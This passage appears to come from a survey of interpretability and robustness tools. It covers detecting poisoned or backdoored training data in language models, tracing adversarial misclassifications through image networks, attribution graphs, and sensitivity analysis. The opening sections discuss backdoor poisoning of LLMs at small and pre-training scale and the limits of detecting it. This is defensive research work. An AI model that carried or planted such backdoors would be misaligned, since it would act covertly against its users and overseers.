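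The lists are also too short to show a group of 250 poisoned examples, since they display ten at most. The histogram might show the group as a cluster of high scores, but only if the scoring method separates it from the clean data.

Reddy and colleagues published a more recent interactive tool with their filtered dataset. It is a web page where users choose how much of Tulu 3 to remove and which parts to filter. They can also pair a removed example with the unsafe response whose gradient is most similar. The tool is meant for preparing data before training, whereas LLM Attributor starts from a specific output.

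### From fine-tuning sets to pre-training data

Researchers have shown that poisoning works in both pre-training and fine-tuning, but all the detection results above come from fine-tuning data. RepT found planted examples in sets of 1,000 or 5,000. SimpleLoRIF processed almost a million examples, but that test measured the effect of removing a large group and had no examples already known to be responsible for the model's behavior. Liu and colleagues ran gradient attribution on models with up to 110 billion parameters, but their speed tests scored only 512 training texts at a time. They also mention TrackStar, a method for attributing outputs to pre-training data.

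Poisoned documents are much rarer in pre-training data than in the backdoor test on Llama 2, where 250 of the 5,000 examples were poisoned. The largest model in the 250-document study was trained on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if the average document has 1,000 tokens. In the Llama 2 test, RepT's top 250 examples included, on average, about 0.5 of the 4,750 clean examples. At the same error rate, more than 27,000 clean documents would rank alongside the 250 poisoned ones, so about 99% of the documents an analyst had to check would be harmless. A test with 5,000 examples is too small to show whether the error rate would be lower in a larger collection.

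RepT would also need some changes, because an ordinary web page has no prompt and response, so there is no obvious pair of positions to compare. Computation is another obstacle, since calculating a full gradient for every document takes roughly as much work as one pass of training. Using a small substitute model greatly reduces this work. At the speed Reddy and colleagues reached, processing 260 million documents would take about 12 days on eight graphics processors if the documents were similar in length to the examples in Tulu 3. However, the substitute might not have learned the backdoor, and its gradients might then not help identify the documents that introduced it.

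An analyst would not always need attribution. The command in Hu and colleagues' attack contains a fixed web address, so anyone who saw an agent run it could search the pre-training data for that address. Attribution is most useful when the output shares no distinctive wording with its source, as when a model trained on insecure code gives harmful advice.

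## A panda classified as a monkey, followed through the network

An adversarial example leaves the training data and the model unchanged, so there is no faulty training example to find. The same network classifies the original and altered images differently, and the difference arises somewhere between the pixels and the output. AEVis, a visual analytics system, helps an analyst look for where it arises. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced it in *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, and Cao, Liu and colleagues (2020) published an extended version under the same title.

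The main example is a photograph of a panda's head. An attack changes the pixels too little for a viewer to notice, but the network ResNet-101 then classifies the photograph as a guenon, a kind of monkey.

ResNet-101 is a convolutional neural network with 101 layers. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image or the output of an earlier layer. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of neurons that all apply the same weights to different parts of the image. These neurons therefore respond to the same pattern, and the positions of the most active ones show where it occurs in the image. Early layers tend to respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later layers to combinations of them, such as ears or faces.

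### Choosing the neurons to look at

A layer can contain more than a million neurons, so an analyst needs a way to pick out the few that matter for a prediction. Liu and colleagues show that choosing the most active ones can mislead. For a photograph of a Shetland sheepdog, the most active neurons they found respond to a ball, which has little to do with the dog's breed.

AEVis instead extracts a datapath, which consists of the neurons that are critical to a prediction and the connections between them. It looks for the smallest set of neurons that can produce nearly the same prediction without the others. To reduce the number of choices, it selects whole feature maps instead of single neurons. If p(x) is the network's prediction for an image x, and p(x; S) is its prediction when only the feature maps in the set S are active, the system looks for the set that minimises

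(p(x) − p(x; S))² + λ|S|.

The first term grows as the prediction changes, and the second grows with the number of feature maps in the set. The constant λ controls the trade-off between accuracy and the size of the set.

Trying every set is impossible, since even 1,000 feature maps have about 10³⁰¹ subsets. The system therefore replaces the choice between "in" and "out" with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, which scales the map's output. The objective becomes

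(p(x) − p(x; z))² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ),

where z is the list of these numbers. An algorithm can now adjust all of them gradually, much as it adjusts weights in training, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The penalty on the sum pushes many of the numbers to zero.

Cao and colleagues took this way of solving the problem from distillation guided routing (DGR), which Wang, Su and colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*. DGR starts every number at 1, makes 30 adjustments and keeps the best result that leaves the top prediction unchanged. On VGG-16, an older image network, it kept 13.5% of the feature maps on average.

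The 2018 version of AEVis used a quicker approximation. It treated each layer separately and estimated the effect of switching off a feature map by multiplying the map's activity by the gradient of the prediction with respect to that activity. One backward pass through the network gives all these gradients. For the sheepdog photograph, this method selected feature maps for the dog's head and ears but none for the ball. It also selected one that responds to white stripes with dark edges, which puzzled the researchers until they looked at more sheepdogs and noticed the white stripe between the eyes.

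### Making two paths comparable

The smallest set is often not unique. Cao and colleagues trained a six-layer network on small photographs and extracted two datapaths for the same image of a deer. They scored about equally well on the objective, but each contained a different feature map for the deer's head. If the system picks one of these feature maps for the original image and the other for the altered image, the paths will appear to differ even though the network processes the two images in the same way.

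To reduce this problem, the 2020 version extracts the paths one after another and adds a penalty for each path's distance from the earlier ones:

γ(‖z − z′‖ + ‖z − z″‖ + …),

where z′ and z″ are the paths already extracted and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Cao and colleagues first tried to optimise all the paths together, but found it hard to preserve every image's predicted class that way.

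The penalty can also hide a real difference. Suppose the path for the first image contains feature map 1 but not feature map 2. For the second image, map 2 alone reproduces the prediction exactly, while map 1 alone leaves a squared error of 0.04. Without the penalty, the system would choose map 2. But switching maps is a distance of √2, so with γ at 0.1 the penalty for choosing map 2 is about 0.14. This is larger than the 0.04 error from map 1, so the system chooses map 1 again, and the two paths look identical.

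The separation an analyst sees therefore depends partly on γ, and possibly on which image comes first. They could extract the paths with several values of γ and in different orders, and trust only the differences that appear in every case.

### The panda at three levels

Cao and colleagues invited back an expert who had worked with the first version. His team had won two contests in attacking image classifiers at the NIPS machine learning conference in 2017. He chose the altered panda because it had been automatically scored as neither an obvious adversarial example nor an unlikely one. He compared it with the original photograph and with ten ordinary photographs of guenons. The system picked the guenon photograph whose datapath was most similar to the altered panda's.

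The top level of the display shows three curves running through the network's layers. The outer curves represent the original panda and the monkey, and the middle one represents the altered panda. Curves that are close together represent similar paths through the network. The middle curve starts next to the original panda's, begins to move away from it at an early layer, and joins the monkey's shortly before the output.

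The position of the middle curve can mislead because it depends on the ratio of the altered panda's distances from the panda and monkey paths. Suppose those two paths are 10 units apart and the altered panda's path is 8 units from each. The display puts its curve halfway between theirs. If the altered panda's path is then 12 units from the panda's but still 8 from the monkey's, its curve moves towards the monkey's, although its path is no closer to the monkey's than before.

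Clicking on a layer opens the second level, a treemap in which each small rectangle represents a feature map. The rectangles are grouped by whether they belong to one path or several. The fill height of each rectangle can show how much more active the feature map is for one image than for another, or how much it contributes to something the analyst has selected. The third level shows a single feature map, with examples of the patterns that activate it and a heat map of its neurons for each image.

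The expert began at a layer where the paths for the original and altered panda photographs had already diverged widely. The feature map whose activity differed most between the two responds to black round shapes such as a panda's ear or eye. Its neurons covering the ear were active for the original photograph but not for the altered one.

The expert selected those neurons and used the system to find which earlier feature maps contributed most to them. The system uses the same kind of optimisation for this, except that the chosen feature maps must preserve the activity of the selected neurons instead of the final prediction. At the layer where the paths first separated, the largest contributor was a feature map for boundaries between black and white. It had responded to the outline of the ear in the original photograph but not in the altered one. He traced other missing patterns back from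 two later layers and reached the same feature map each time. He concluded that the missed outline was the root cause of the network's failure to recognise the panda.

The expert then looked at why the network chose a monkey. Near the output, a feature map for monkeys was active in the upper part of the altered photograph. He traced this to a feature map for monkey faces, which was active over a dark strip with a lighter patch on either side, and then to an earlier feature map for animals' eyes. The eye map was active over a small spot in the top right corner that looked like an eye, apparently because of the attack. According to the expert, this false eye led the network to detect a monkey's face.

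In the 2018 analysis of the same photograph, the researchers had also found the undetected ear, but they attributed the monkey classification to the dark strip alone. This explanation persuaded them because the strip resembles a guenon's face. Two years later, the expert noticed that the original photograph contains the same strip, yet the network does not detect a monkey's face there. The strip may therefore be part of the cause, but it cannot be all of it.

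The supposed root cause of the network's failure to recognize the panda also changed between the two versions, from a feature map for ears to an earlier one for boundaries. Each analysis stopped at the layer where its display first showed a clear separation. A more sensitive display might lead an analyst to stop at an even earlier layer.

### A cannon and a second network

In the 2018 study, the expert also examined a photograph of a cannon that the network classified as a racket after the attack, with a probability of 0.997. A feature map for cannon wheels responded less to the altered image, which the expert traced to an earlier failure to detect the wheel's shafts. He suspected that the attack had blurred their edges. In the altered image, streaks on the ground activated a feature map for nets, and the gun mount activated one for the throat of a racket. The same streaks and mount activated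 these feature maps less strongly in the original photograph.

In the 2018 study, a second expert tested the altered panda on VGG-16, a network the attacker had no access to when creating the image. VGG-16 classified it as a beagle with a score of 0.46, compared with 0.75 to 1.0 for ordinary photographs of beagles. The display showed no clear layer where the paths joined, so he had to choose one from experience. He found that a feature map for a beagle's black nose was active over the panda's black ear. Such an explanation therefore applies to one network, even when another network also misclassifies the same image.

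### How often the paths separate and join

Because there is no list of correct datapaths to check the results against, Cao and colleagues measured how often the paths show the expected pattern, in which the altered image leaves its original class's path and joins the new class's. They altered ten images from each of 100 classes and compared each misclassified one with 20 ordinary images of the class the network had chosen. For each layer, they took the altered image's distance from the original image's path and subtracted its distance from the new class's path. They counted the pattern as present if this difference rose at each of the last eight layers and was largest at the end.

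The table shows the average number of patterns per altered image, counting only the one, three or five ordinary images with the most similar paths.

| Ordinary images counted | DGR | AEVis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.064 | 0.123 |
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.209 |

AEVis found more patterns than DGR, but they were still rare, appearing in about 4% of comparisons (0.209 divided by five). The rate was about 8% for pandas and about 13% for pizza, the highest of the ten classes tested in more detail. These low rates suggest that the clear picture in the panda case is not typical. The paths may still converge more often than the rates indicate, because one small reversal in eight layers is enough to rule out a pattern.

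A higher score is also weak evidence that the paths are right. Cao and colleagues added the sharing penalty to make this pattern easier to see, and the test then gives the method a higher score for showing it. A method that produced the pattern artificially would score well too.

Wang and colleagues offer better evidence that the paths contain information about attacks. They trained a classifier to tell altered images from ordinary ones using only their DGR paths. Trained on one image from each class, the best version scored a random altered image higher than a random ordinary one about 90% of the time. Most of these attacks targeted unrelated classes. When an attack turned a tabby cat into a tiger cat, the paths of altered and ordinary images hardly differed, because the two classes already share most of their paths. A display of the paths could therefore look normal even when the prediction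 is wrong.

### Comparing weak and strong attacks in Bluff

AEVis compares a few images at a time. Das, Park and colleagues (2020) built *Bluff* to summarise hundreds of altered images from one class and to compare attacks of different strengths. It runs in a web browser and shows activation pathways, made up of the most active or most affected neurons in each layer and the strongest connections between them. Bluff treats each feature map as a single neuron.

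The system scores each neuron by taking its highest activity anywhere in an image, then the median of that value over a set of images. It computes this score for unaltered images of the original class, unaltered images of the attacker's target class, and successfully attacked images at each of ten attack strengths. In every layer, it keeps the ten highest-scoring neurons for each class and the five highest-scoring for each strength. Colours show whether a neuron is important to the original class, the target class, both, or only the attacked images.

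In one example, the attack makes the network InceptionV1 classify diamondback snakes as vine snakes. Several neurons important only to the altered images respond to blue things, such as blue birds. Vine snakes are green, so an analyst who looked only for vine-snake features would have missed these neurons.

To compare attacks, Bluff draws each neuron as two nested rectangles. It colours the inner rectangle if the neuron belongs to the weaker attack's pathway, and the outer one if it belongs to the stronger attack's. At two attack strengths, Das and colleagues counted the neurons that were important only to altered images.

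| Attack | Strength 0.1 | Strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback snake to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

The Bluff paper concludes that weak attacks rely on many unrelated features, such as spider legs and car hoods in the snake example, and calls this "death by a thousand cuts". The counts in all three cases fit this conclusion, but they also fit other explanations. A strong attack can presumably make an image activate the same neurons as images of the target class, and Bluff then stops counting those neurons as belonging only to the attack. Bluff also uses only the images on which an attack succeeds, and the weak attack probably succeeds on fewer, so the two columns may describe different photographs. Restricting both columns to images on which both attacks succeed would remove this second problem.

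Bluff also selects neurons by activity, the criterion that picked out the ball in the sheepdog photograph. A neuron for spider legs may become active during an attack without having much effect on the prediction.

### Whether the named neurons cause the error

A large difference in activity is easy to see, but its effect depends on the rest of the network. Suppose the score for "panda" is a weighted sum of two feature maps' activities, and the score for "monkey" is fixed at 1.5.

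| | Feature map A | Feature map B | Panda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.01 | 2 | |
| Activity, original image | 10 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Activity, altered image | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Altered image with A restored | 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Altered image with B restored | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |

A display that ranks feature maps by their difference in activity puts A first, because A's activity falls by 10 and B's by only 0.6. But restoring A leaves the image classified as a monkey, while restoring B changes the classification back to panda.

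Neither AEVis nor Bluff includes a test like this. In AEVis, the expert never restored the boundary feature map's original activity to see whether the prediction returned to "panda". The contribution scores are better evidence than a difference in activity alone because they take some account of the connections between layers. However, they identify a set of feature maps that can preserve a neuron's activity, and do not show that restoring one of them would correct the final prediction. Cao and colleagues use the word "speculated" for several of the expert's conclusions, though they also call the missed outline the root cause. Das and colleagues planned to let users delete neurons and watch the prediction change, but the published version of Bluff does not include this feature.

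A simple test would restore the boundary feature map's original activity around the ear. If this turned the prediction back to "panda", the missed outline would be a necessary part of this error. The reverse test would put the map's altered values into the original photograph's run, to see whether the missed outline is enough to cause the error by itself. Repeating both tests with other feature maps from the same layer would show whether these effects are specific to the boundary map.

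Restoring the original pixels around the ear would be even simpler, but it would not separate the two parts of the expert's explanation. The network misses the ear and falsely detects a monkey's eye in the same region of the photograph, so restoring that region would correct both errors. Testing them separately would require a change inside the network.

For each image, Wang and colleagues switched off the 1% of DGR's selected feature maps that had the highest values, which made up 0.13% of all feature maps. The network's accuracy fell by 34 percentage points. This shows that the top-ranked feature maps matter as a group, but the experiment did not test whether any of them explain why an altered image's prediction changed.

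Searching for the smallest set of neurons that preserves a prediction can also select neurons that played no part in the original prediction. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) point out in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* that switching off one neuron changes the inputs of later ones, so a neuron that was inactive in the full network can become active and enter the selected set.

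They first demonstrated this with an algorithm they designed to find such neurons. It reduced VGG-16 to 10% of its neurons, and about 69% of the neurons it kept had originally been inactive. They then tested DGR, which is not designed to find them. When every value started at 1, as in Wang and colleagues' own experiments, about 8% of the top tenth of neurons had been inactive. Random starting values led to paths much further from the original activity, so the result depends on a setting unrelated to the image.

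Khakzar and colleagues did not test AEVis, but its 2020 version has a similar objective and may have the same problem. The approximation in the 2018 version avoids it by giving inactive feature maps an estimated effect of zero, which keeps them out of the path. Khakzar and colleagues recommend a related approach, selecting neurons by their estimated contribution to the full network's output. They checked their choices partly by generating images that strongly activate the selected neurons. For a photograph of a bird, their top neuron responded to a bird's eye, while most of the methods based on smallest sets picked neurons unrelated to the photograph.

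### Attribution graphs and interventions

Researchers who study language models now often trace features learned by a separate model instead of the network's own neurons, because a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced attribution graphs for tracing these features. Willison describes the paper in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, along with a companion study of the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The companion study found that the model uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

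A language model of this kind alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The method trains components called transcoders to imitate the MLPs. Each transcoder has many features, but only a few are active for any one token, and they are usually easier to interpret than neurons. The model with transcoders in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model.

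The replacement model is still too complicated to trace directly, because its attention patterns depend on the input. The method therefore fixes these patterns, and the other nonlinear steps, at the values they have for the prompt under study. What remains is linear, so each active feature has a definite direct effect on every later one. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to models that process images as well as text, gives the formula

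A = a × w,

where a is the activity of the earlier feature and w is the weight of its connection to the later one. The weight combines what the earlier feature adds to the model's internal state, how the fixed layers pass it on, and how strongly the later feature responds to it. If a feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the later feature's input. With a connection of −0.5, it would subtract 1.5.

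The graph shows all but the weakest of these effects as arrows from the prompt's tokens through the features to the possible next tokens. The arrows show direction as well as size, unlike the edges in Ma and colleagues' neighbour graph for the spam filter, which show only size. The graph also includes error nodes for the part of the original computation that the transcoders fail to reproduce.

The arrows are exact only for the replacement model with its attention fixed. The original model may work differently, so researchers test the graph by intervening on that model. The open-source tool *circuit-tracer* lets a user set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. If the graph shows a feature supporting a word, switching that feature off should make the word less likely.

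Hanna and Ameisen used this approach to study whether language models plan rhymes in advance. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), they set two conditions that could prove the claim wrong. A feature must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and it must causally affect that word. The first condition alone would be similar to the evidence in AEVis, where a feature map's activity matches the expert's explanation, but testing the second requires an intervention.

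Interventions can mislead too. Setting a feature to a value far outside its normal range may produce effects that no real prompt would cause. Using a value from a run on another prompt reduces this risk, as when the boundary feature map's activity is taken from the original panda. If either of two features is enough for the model to predict a word, switching off only one changes little. Similarly, removing one of the three inserted points did not restore the one-feature classifier's prediction.

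Researchers have begun to use attribution graphs for images as well. *DifFRACT* (2026) builds them for the image generator FLUX.1 schnell and compares 86 of them with the behaviour of the original model. After pruning, the median graph still has 310 nodes for a feature in the part of the model that processes the image, and 493 for a feature in the part that processes the text.

People still have to interpret graphs of this size. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, human experts work out the final circuit from the graph, while *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* groups related features automatically to reduce labelling work. An intervention can confirm that a feature affects the output, but not that its label is right. Restoring the ear feature map might turn the monkey back into a panda even if the neurons respond to any dark round patch.

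## Many input changes compared at once

AEVis and Bluff, the displays in the previous section, show how a network processed images that were already altered. Often an analyst doesn't yet know which alterations matter. One way to find out is a sweep, which applies many different changes to an input to see which ones shift the prediction.

*Interactive Analysis of CNN Robustness* (Sietzen, Lechner and colleagues, 2021) presents a tool for this called Perturber. It runs in a web browser and shows a 3D scene with an animal or a vehicle. As the user changes the scene with sliders, the program renders it as an image and a classifier immediately makes a new prediction. The classifier is Inception-V1, trained on photographs from 1,000 classes. The researchers chose a dog as the main object because 90 of these classes are dog breeds, so many of the network's neurons respond to snouts, fur or ears.

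A rendered scene makes it easy to separate changes that usually occur together. Moving a real dog from a lawn to a street changes the light on its fur as well as the background. In Perturber, the user can change either one alone. The tool offers more than 20 kinds of change, in seven groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Geometry | Moving the camera around the object, zooming, tilting the image |
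| Scene | Replacing or blurring the background, changing the lighting, removing the object's texture |
| Shape | Morphing a dog into a cat, or a fire truck into a race car |
| Colour | Shifting the hue, reducing the saturation |
| Frequency | Weakening either the fine detail or the broad areas of light and dark |
| Spatial | Cutting the image into a grid and shuffling the squares |
| Adversarial | Attacking the classifier with projected gradient descent |

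Projected gradient descent resembles the fast gradient sign method but takes several small steps instead of one, keeping the total change within a limit. The first step takes about ten seconds on a powerful computer, which is too slow to repeat whenever the user moves a slider, so the program computes the attack once and lets the user fade it in and out.

### A standard and a more robust classifier

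Perturber can run two classifiers on the same scene and list the five most likely classes for each. Below the scene, it shows selected neurons from both networks, each with a picture of the pattern that activates it most and a heat map of where it responds in the current image.

Comparing single neurons across two networks usually makes little sense, because separate training runs give the neurons different roles. Sietzen and colleagues therefore made the more robust classifiers by training the standard one further, so that each neuron would keep roughly the same role. The match is only approximate, since the pattern that most strongly activates a given neuron differs noticeably between versions.

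They trained one version on adversarial examples and the other on photographs that a program had repainted in the styles of various paintings. Repainting disrupts an object's texture but leaves its shape recognisable. Earlier research had found that standard networks rely too much on texture.

A user can reproduce that finding with the sliders within minutes. When the user removes the dog's texture, the standard classifier predicts a piggy bank, while the version trained on adversarial examples predicts a Siberian husky. The standard classifier predicts a cat breed when the user gives the dog a cat's texture, but not when the user morphs the dog's shape into a cat's. It still predicts a dog breed after the program cuts the picture into 49 squares and shuffles them.

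Sietzen and colleagues also rotated a silhouette of the dog. The standard classifier's predictions kept changing, especially when the dog faced the camera, whereas the version trained on repainted photographs consistently predicted a white wolf. Its predictions were more stable but not clearly more accurate, because a silhouette has no definite breed.

### What five researchers found, and two checks

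Five machine-learning researchers tried the tool, three of whom co-wrote the paper. Four explored it for about an hour each on a video call, and the fifth sent a written report. Most looked for ways to make a model fail. Three were surprised that zooming or rotating the scene could easily disturb the classifier trained on adversarial examples. Two noticed that this classifier was very sensitive to the background. When the scene contained a race car, it gave the correct class a probability of 11% on grass and 7% on plain green. In contrast, blurring the background hardly affected the standard classifier.

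Blur did not harm the version trained on repainted photographs more than the standard classifier in the scene one researcher chose, although he had expected it to. In the paper's example, an adversarial attack on the fire truck lowered the probability of the correct class to 0.1% in the standard classifier and to 6% in the adversarially trained one, so another researcher was wrong to conclude that such attacks affect only the standard classifier.

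Someone looking for failures with 20 sliders will almost certainly find some, but a few rendered objects cannot show how common those failures are. Sietzen and colleagues therefore measured two of the reported weaknesses on another network, ResNet50, again comparing a standard version with an adversarially trained one.

An existing test measured the effect of backgrounds by placing objects from photographs on misleading ones. The standard network classified 22.3% of the images correctly and the adversarially trained one 12.3%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary images too, so backgrounds may not explain all of this gap. Comparing each network's accuracy with and without the misleading backgrounds would separate the two effects.

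For rotation, Sietzen and colleagues rendered four objects from 28 viewpoints each. They took the ten classes with the highest scores in a reference view and measured how much those scores changed as the camera turned. The scores changed considerably more in the adversarially trained network for three of the four objects. This supports their observation, but the changes aren't necessarily errors, since scores can change while the top class stays the same. As far as they knew, nobody had discussed either weakness before.

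The researchers made most of their discoveries by watching the predictions. Finding a neuron that reacts to a particular change can take a long time because the network has thousands of neurons. Perturber is therefore better at showing which changes matter than at tracing how they act inside the network.

### One-pixel tests on decision trees

Perturber's users choose most of the changes themselves. *TA3* (Jin and Chen, 2024), a system for testing image classifiers against changes to a single pixel, uses a search algorithm to choose them. The classifiers are decision trees. At each step, a tree compares one feature of the image with a threshold, and the result determines which branch to follow, until the path ends at a class.

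In the experiments, the features are 15 weighted sums of the pixels, found by PCA, so changing one pixel can shift all 15 slightly. The prediction changes only if a feature crosses a threshold on the image's path and the new path ends in a different class.

A tree has no useful gradient, because its prediction stays constant until a feature crosses a threshold. TA3 instead uses differential evolution, which needs only the model's outputs. The algorithm encodes each possible change to a colour image as the pixel's two coordinates and its new red, green and blue values. It starts with a population of candidate changes, combines them to make new ones, and keeps those that make a wrong prediction more likely. The original attack looks for the single best pixel, but TA3 generates many attacks so that the user can see how the tree responds to similar changes.

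Suppose a tree that sorts images into two classes makes these predictions for 100 images, each attacked once.

| Before the attack | After the attack | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 58 |
| Right | Wrong | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 22 |

The attacks changed 20 predictions but lowered accuracy only from 70% to 66%. Jin and Chen measure these changes with three pairs of rates, each adding up to 100%. The attack-breach rate is the share of all predictions that changed (20%), and the model-robustness rate is the share that did not (80%). The adversarial-impact rate is the share of all predictions that changed from right to wrong (12%), and the attack-failure rate is the remaining 88%. The intended-perturbation rate is the share of changed predictions that became wrong (60%), and the unintended-perturbation rate is the share that the attacks accidentally corrected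 (40%).

These definitions assume two classes. With ten classes, an attack can also turn one wrong answer into another, which the measures do not count as a change.

TA3 plots the rates as the search proceeds. Jin and Chen used these plots to compare trees with two, four, six and eight levels of questions. On small colour photographs and on handwritten digits, attacks changed the predictions of the more accurate trees more often. Depth may explain this for digits, where the more accurate trees were also deeper. A tree with two levels has at most four end points, so it can predict only four of the ten digits, and each image has only two thresholds to cross.

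Accuracy is not a reliable guide to vulnerability, however. When Jin and Chen trained trees on pictures of clothing and varied the number of features considered at each split, the more accurate trees' predictions were harder to change. Many successful attacks on the two least accurate trees changed a wrong prediction to the correct one. Such accidental corrections also accounted for part of the deepest tree's apparent vulnerability on the colour photographs.

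One display has a row for each class, with darker cells where more attacks succeeded. In tests on 100 images per class, some kinds of digits and clothing were clearly easier to attack than others, a difference that an average over all ten classes would hide. Another display draws the attacked pixel's path across the image and marks the successes to show whether they cluster in one area. A diagram of the tree shows where altered images leave their correct path. Jin and Chen tested the system on models but did not measure whether these displays help people find weaknesses.

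### Local and global sensitivity in tables

Analysts have long used sensitivity analysis to study how input changes affect predictions from tabular data. Local sensitivity analysis measures how the prediction for one record responds to changes in its features. Global sensitivity analysis varies each feature across its whole range and measures how much of the variation in predictions comes from that feature.

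*A Visual Tool for Interactive Model Explanation using Sensitivity Analysis* (Schuler, 2025) presents SAInT, which combines global sensitivity analysis with local explanations. The tool trains several models on a table, selects the one with the lowest error and charts its global sensitivity. Clicking on a record shows a local explanation from LIME or SHAP. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions for altered copies of the record. SHAP averages each feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, much as Data Shapley does for training examples.

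The global chart shows Sobol indices. The first-order index of a feature X₁ is

S₁ = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y),

where Y is the prediction and E[Y | X₁] is the average prediction at a given value of X₁. The index is the share of the variance in predictions that X₁ explains by itself.

Suppose a model approves a loan only if the applicant has both a job and savings. Half of all applicants have a job, half have savings, and the two are unrelated.

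| Job | Savings | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 |
| Yes | No | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The average prediction is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The average is 0 for applicants without a job and 0.5 for those with one. The variance of these two averages is 0.0625, so the first-order index for having a job is 0.0625/0.1875, or one third. Savings have the same index. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two features. The total-order index adds a feature's interactions to its own effect, so it is two thirds for each feature.

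A local analysis can miss both features. If an applicant has neither a job nor savings, changing only one of them leaves the prediction at 0, so both appear irrelevant. But losing either one reverses the decision for an applicant who has both. The chart in SAInT shows the two indices side by side, and a large gap between them indicates that a feature acts mainly in combination with others.

Global indices can also mislead. Schuler trained a model on records of 891 *Titanic* passengers to predict who survived. Passenger class and sex were the main factors in the local explanations for both a 19-year-old man in third class and a 17-year-old woman in first class. In the global chart, however, sex had less influence than class, age, and the number of siblings or spouses aboard.

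The difference may arise because SAInT stores sex as two columns, one for female and one for male, and each fully determines the other. Schuler notes that strongly correlated features divide the influence between them, which dilutes the result, and that the tool warns the user when this happens. The standard calculation also varies each column separately, so it can include passengers who are both male and female, or neither. An analyst who removed every feature with a low index might therefore discard one of the most informative. Schuler removed only the fare and the number of parents or children aboard. She plans a user study of the tool.

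### Telling an effect from random variation

The image classifiers and decision trees above always give the same prediction for the same input, so any difference in prediction comes from the change to the input. A language model usually picks each token partly at random. If it answers a question with "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time, two runs of the identical prompt will disagree 42% of the time. A single different answer after a change of wording is therefore not enough to show that the wording caused it.

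Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024) address this problem in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis, compares many answers to the original prompt with many answers to the altered one. It has four steps:

1. Collect the same number of answers to each prompt, for example 20.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity between pairs of answers. The 190 pairs of original answers show how much the model varies without any change. The 400 pairs that combine an original answer with an answer to the altered prompt show how far the two groups differ.
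3. Measure the difference between these two sets of similarities. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero if the sets have the same distribution and grows as they overlap less. This is the effect size.
4. Shuffle the answers between the two prompts many times and recompute the effect size. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an effect at least as large as the real one.

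The shuffle must move whole answers between the groups. Each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarities are not independent. Shuffling them individually would make chance differences look significant too often. Rauba and colleagues pool whole answers in their appendix, although their main description refers to shuffling the similarities.

One test put "Act as" and a profession in front of a medical question to GPT-3.5. Medical professions did not significantly change the answers, but a varied set of other professions did. The medical roles may still have had a small effect that would take more samples to detect.

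They also paraphrased questions for nine models that are now old and counted how often the answers changed significantly. The share ranged from 5% for GPT-3.5 to 45% for a small model designed to write image prompts. Because p-values below 0.05 count as significant, about 5% of paraphrases should pass by chance even if none has an effect, so GPT-3.5's result is what we would expect from a model unaffected by paraphrasing. Its average effect size was still 0.22, compared with 0.29 for the most sensitive model, so much of each effect size may be random variation.

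Rauba and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that more advanced models are more robust. GPT-2, from 2019, had a lower share (18%) than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (25%), and the results varied widely between runs.

Testing many changes also creates false alarms. If 20 changes have no effect and the analyst tests each at the 0.05 level, the chance that at least one appears significant is 64%. The method can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more tests. The method also depends on how similarity is measured, as Rauba and colleagues acknowledge. An embedding may place "take 10 mg" and "take 100 mg" close together, although the difference could harm a patient.

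### Prompt sensitivity inside the model

Prompt sensitivity is a model's tendency to respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined it in 50 open models. They gave each model multiple-choice questions in five formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. They then broke down each model's score for the correct answer into the effects of combinations of words.

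For two words, the effect of the combination is

score with both − score with only the first − score with only the second + score with neither.

One example is "green hand", an idiom for a beginner. If the model's score is 2.0 with both words, 0.5 with only "green", 0.4 with only "hand" and 0.2 with neither, the combination contributes 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.3 beyond the words' separate effects. Larger combinations follow the same pattern of additions and subtractions. A question with 13 words, including the answer options, has 8,192 versions with different words hidden, and the full calculation needs the model's score for every one.

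In one case, changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" made a model give the wrong answer to a question about which animal does not lay eggs. The combined effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, but that of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. Across the tests, when the answer changed, about half of the important combinations switched between supporting and opposing the correct answer. Most of these combinations were unstable even when the answer stayed the same, which comparing answers cannot reveal.

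Qin and colleagues averaged these relative changes into a sensitivity score with a maximum of 2. The 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75. Weak effects can raise the score considerably, because a combination that barely counts as important and then disappears contributes the full 2 to the average. The ranking of the models is still stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.99 between different thresholds for importance. Models with lower scores tended to give more consistent answers.

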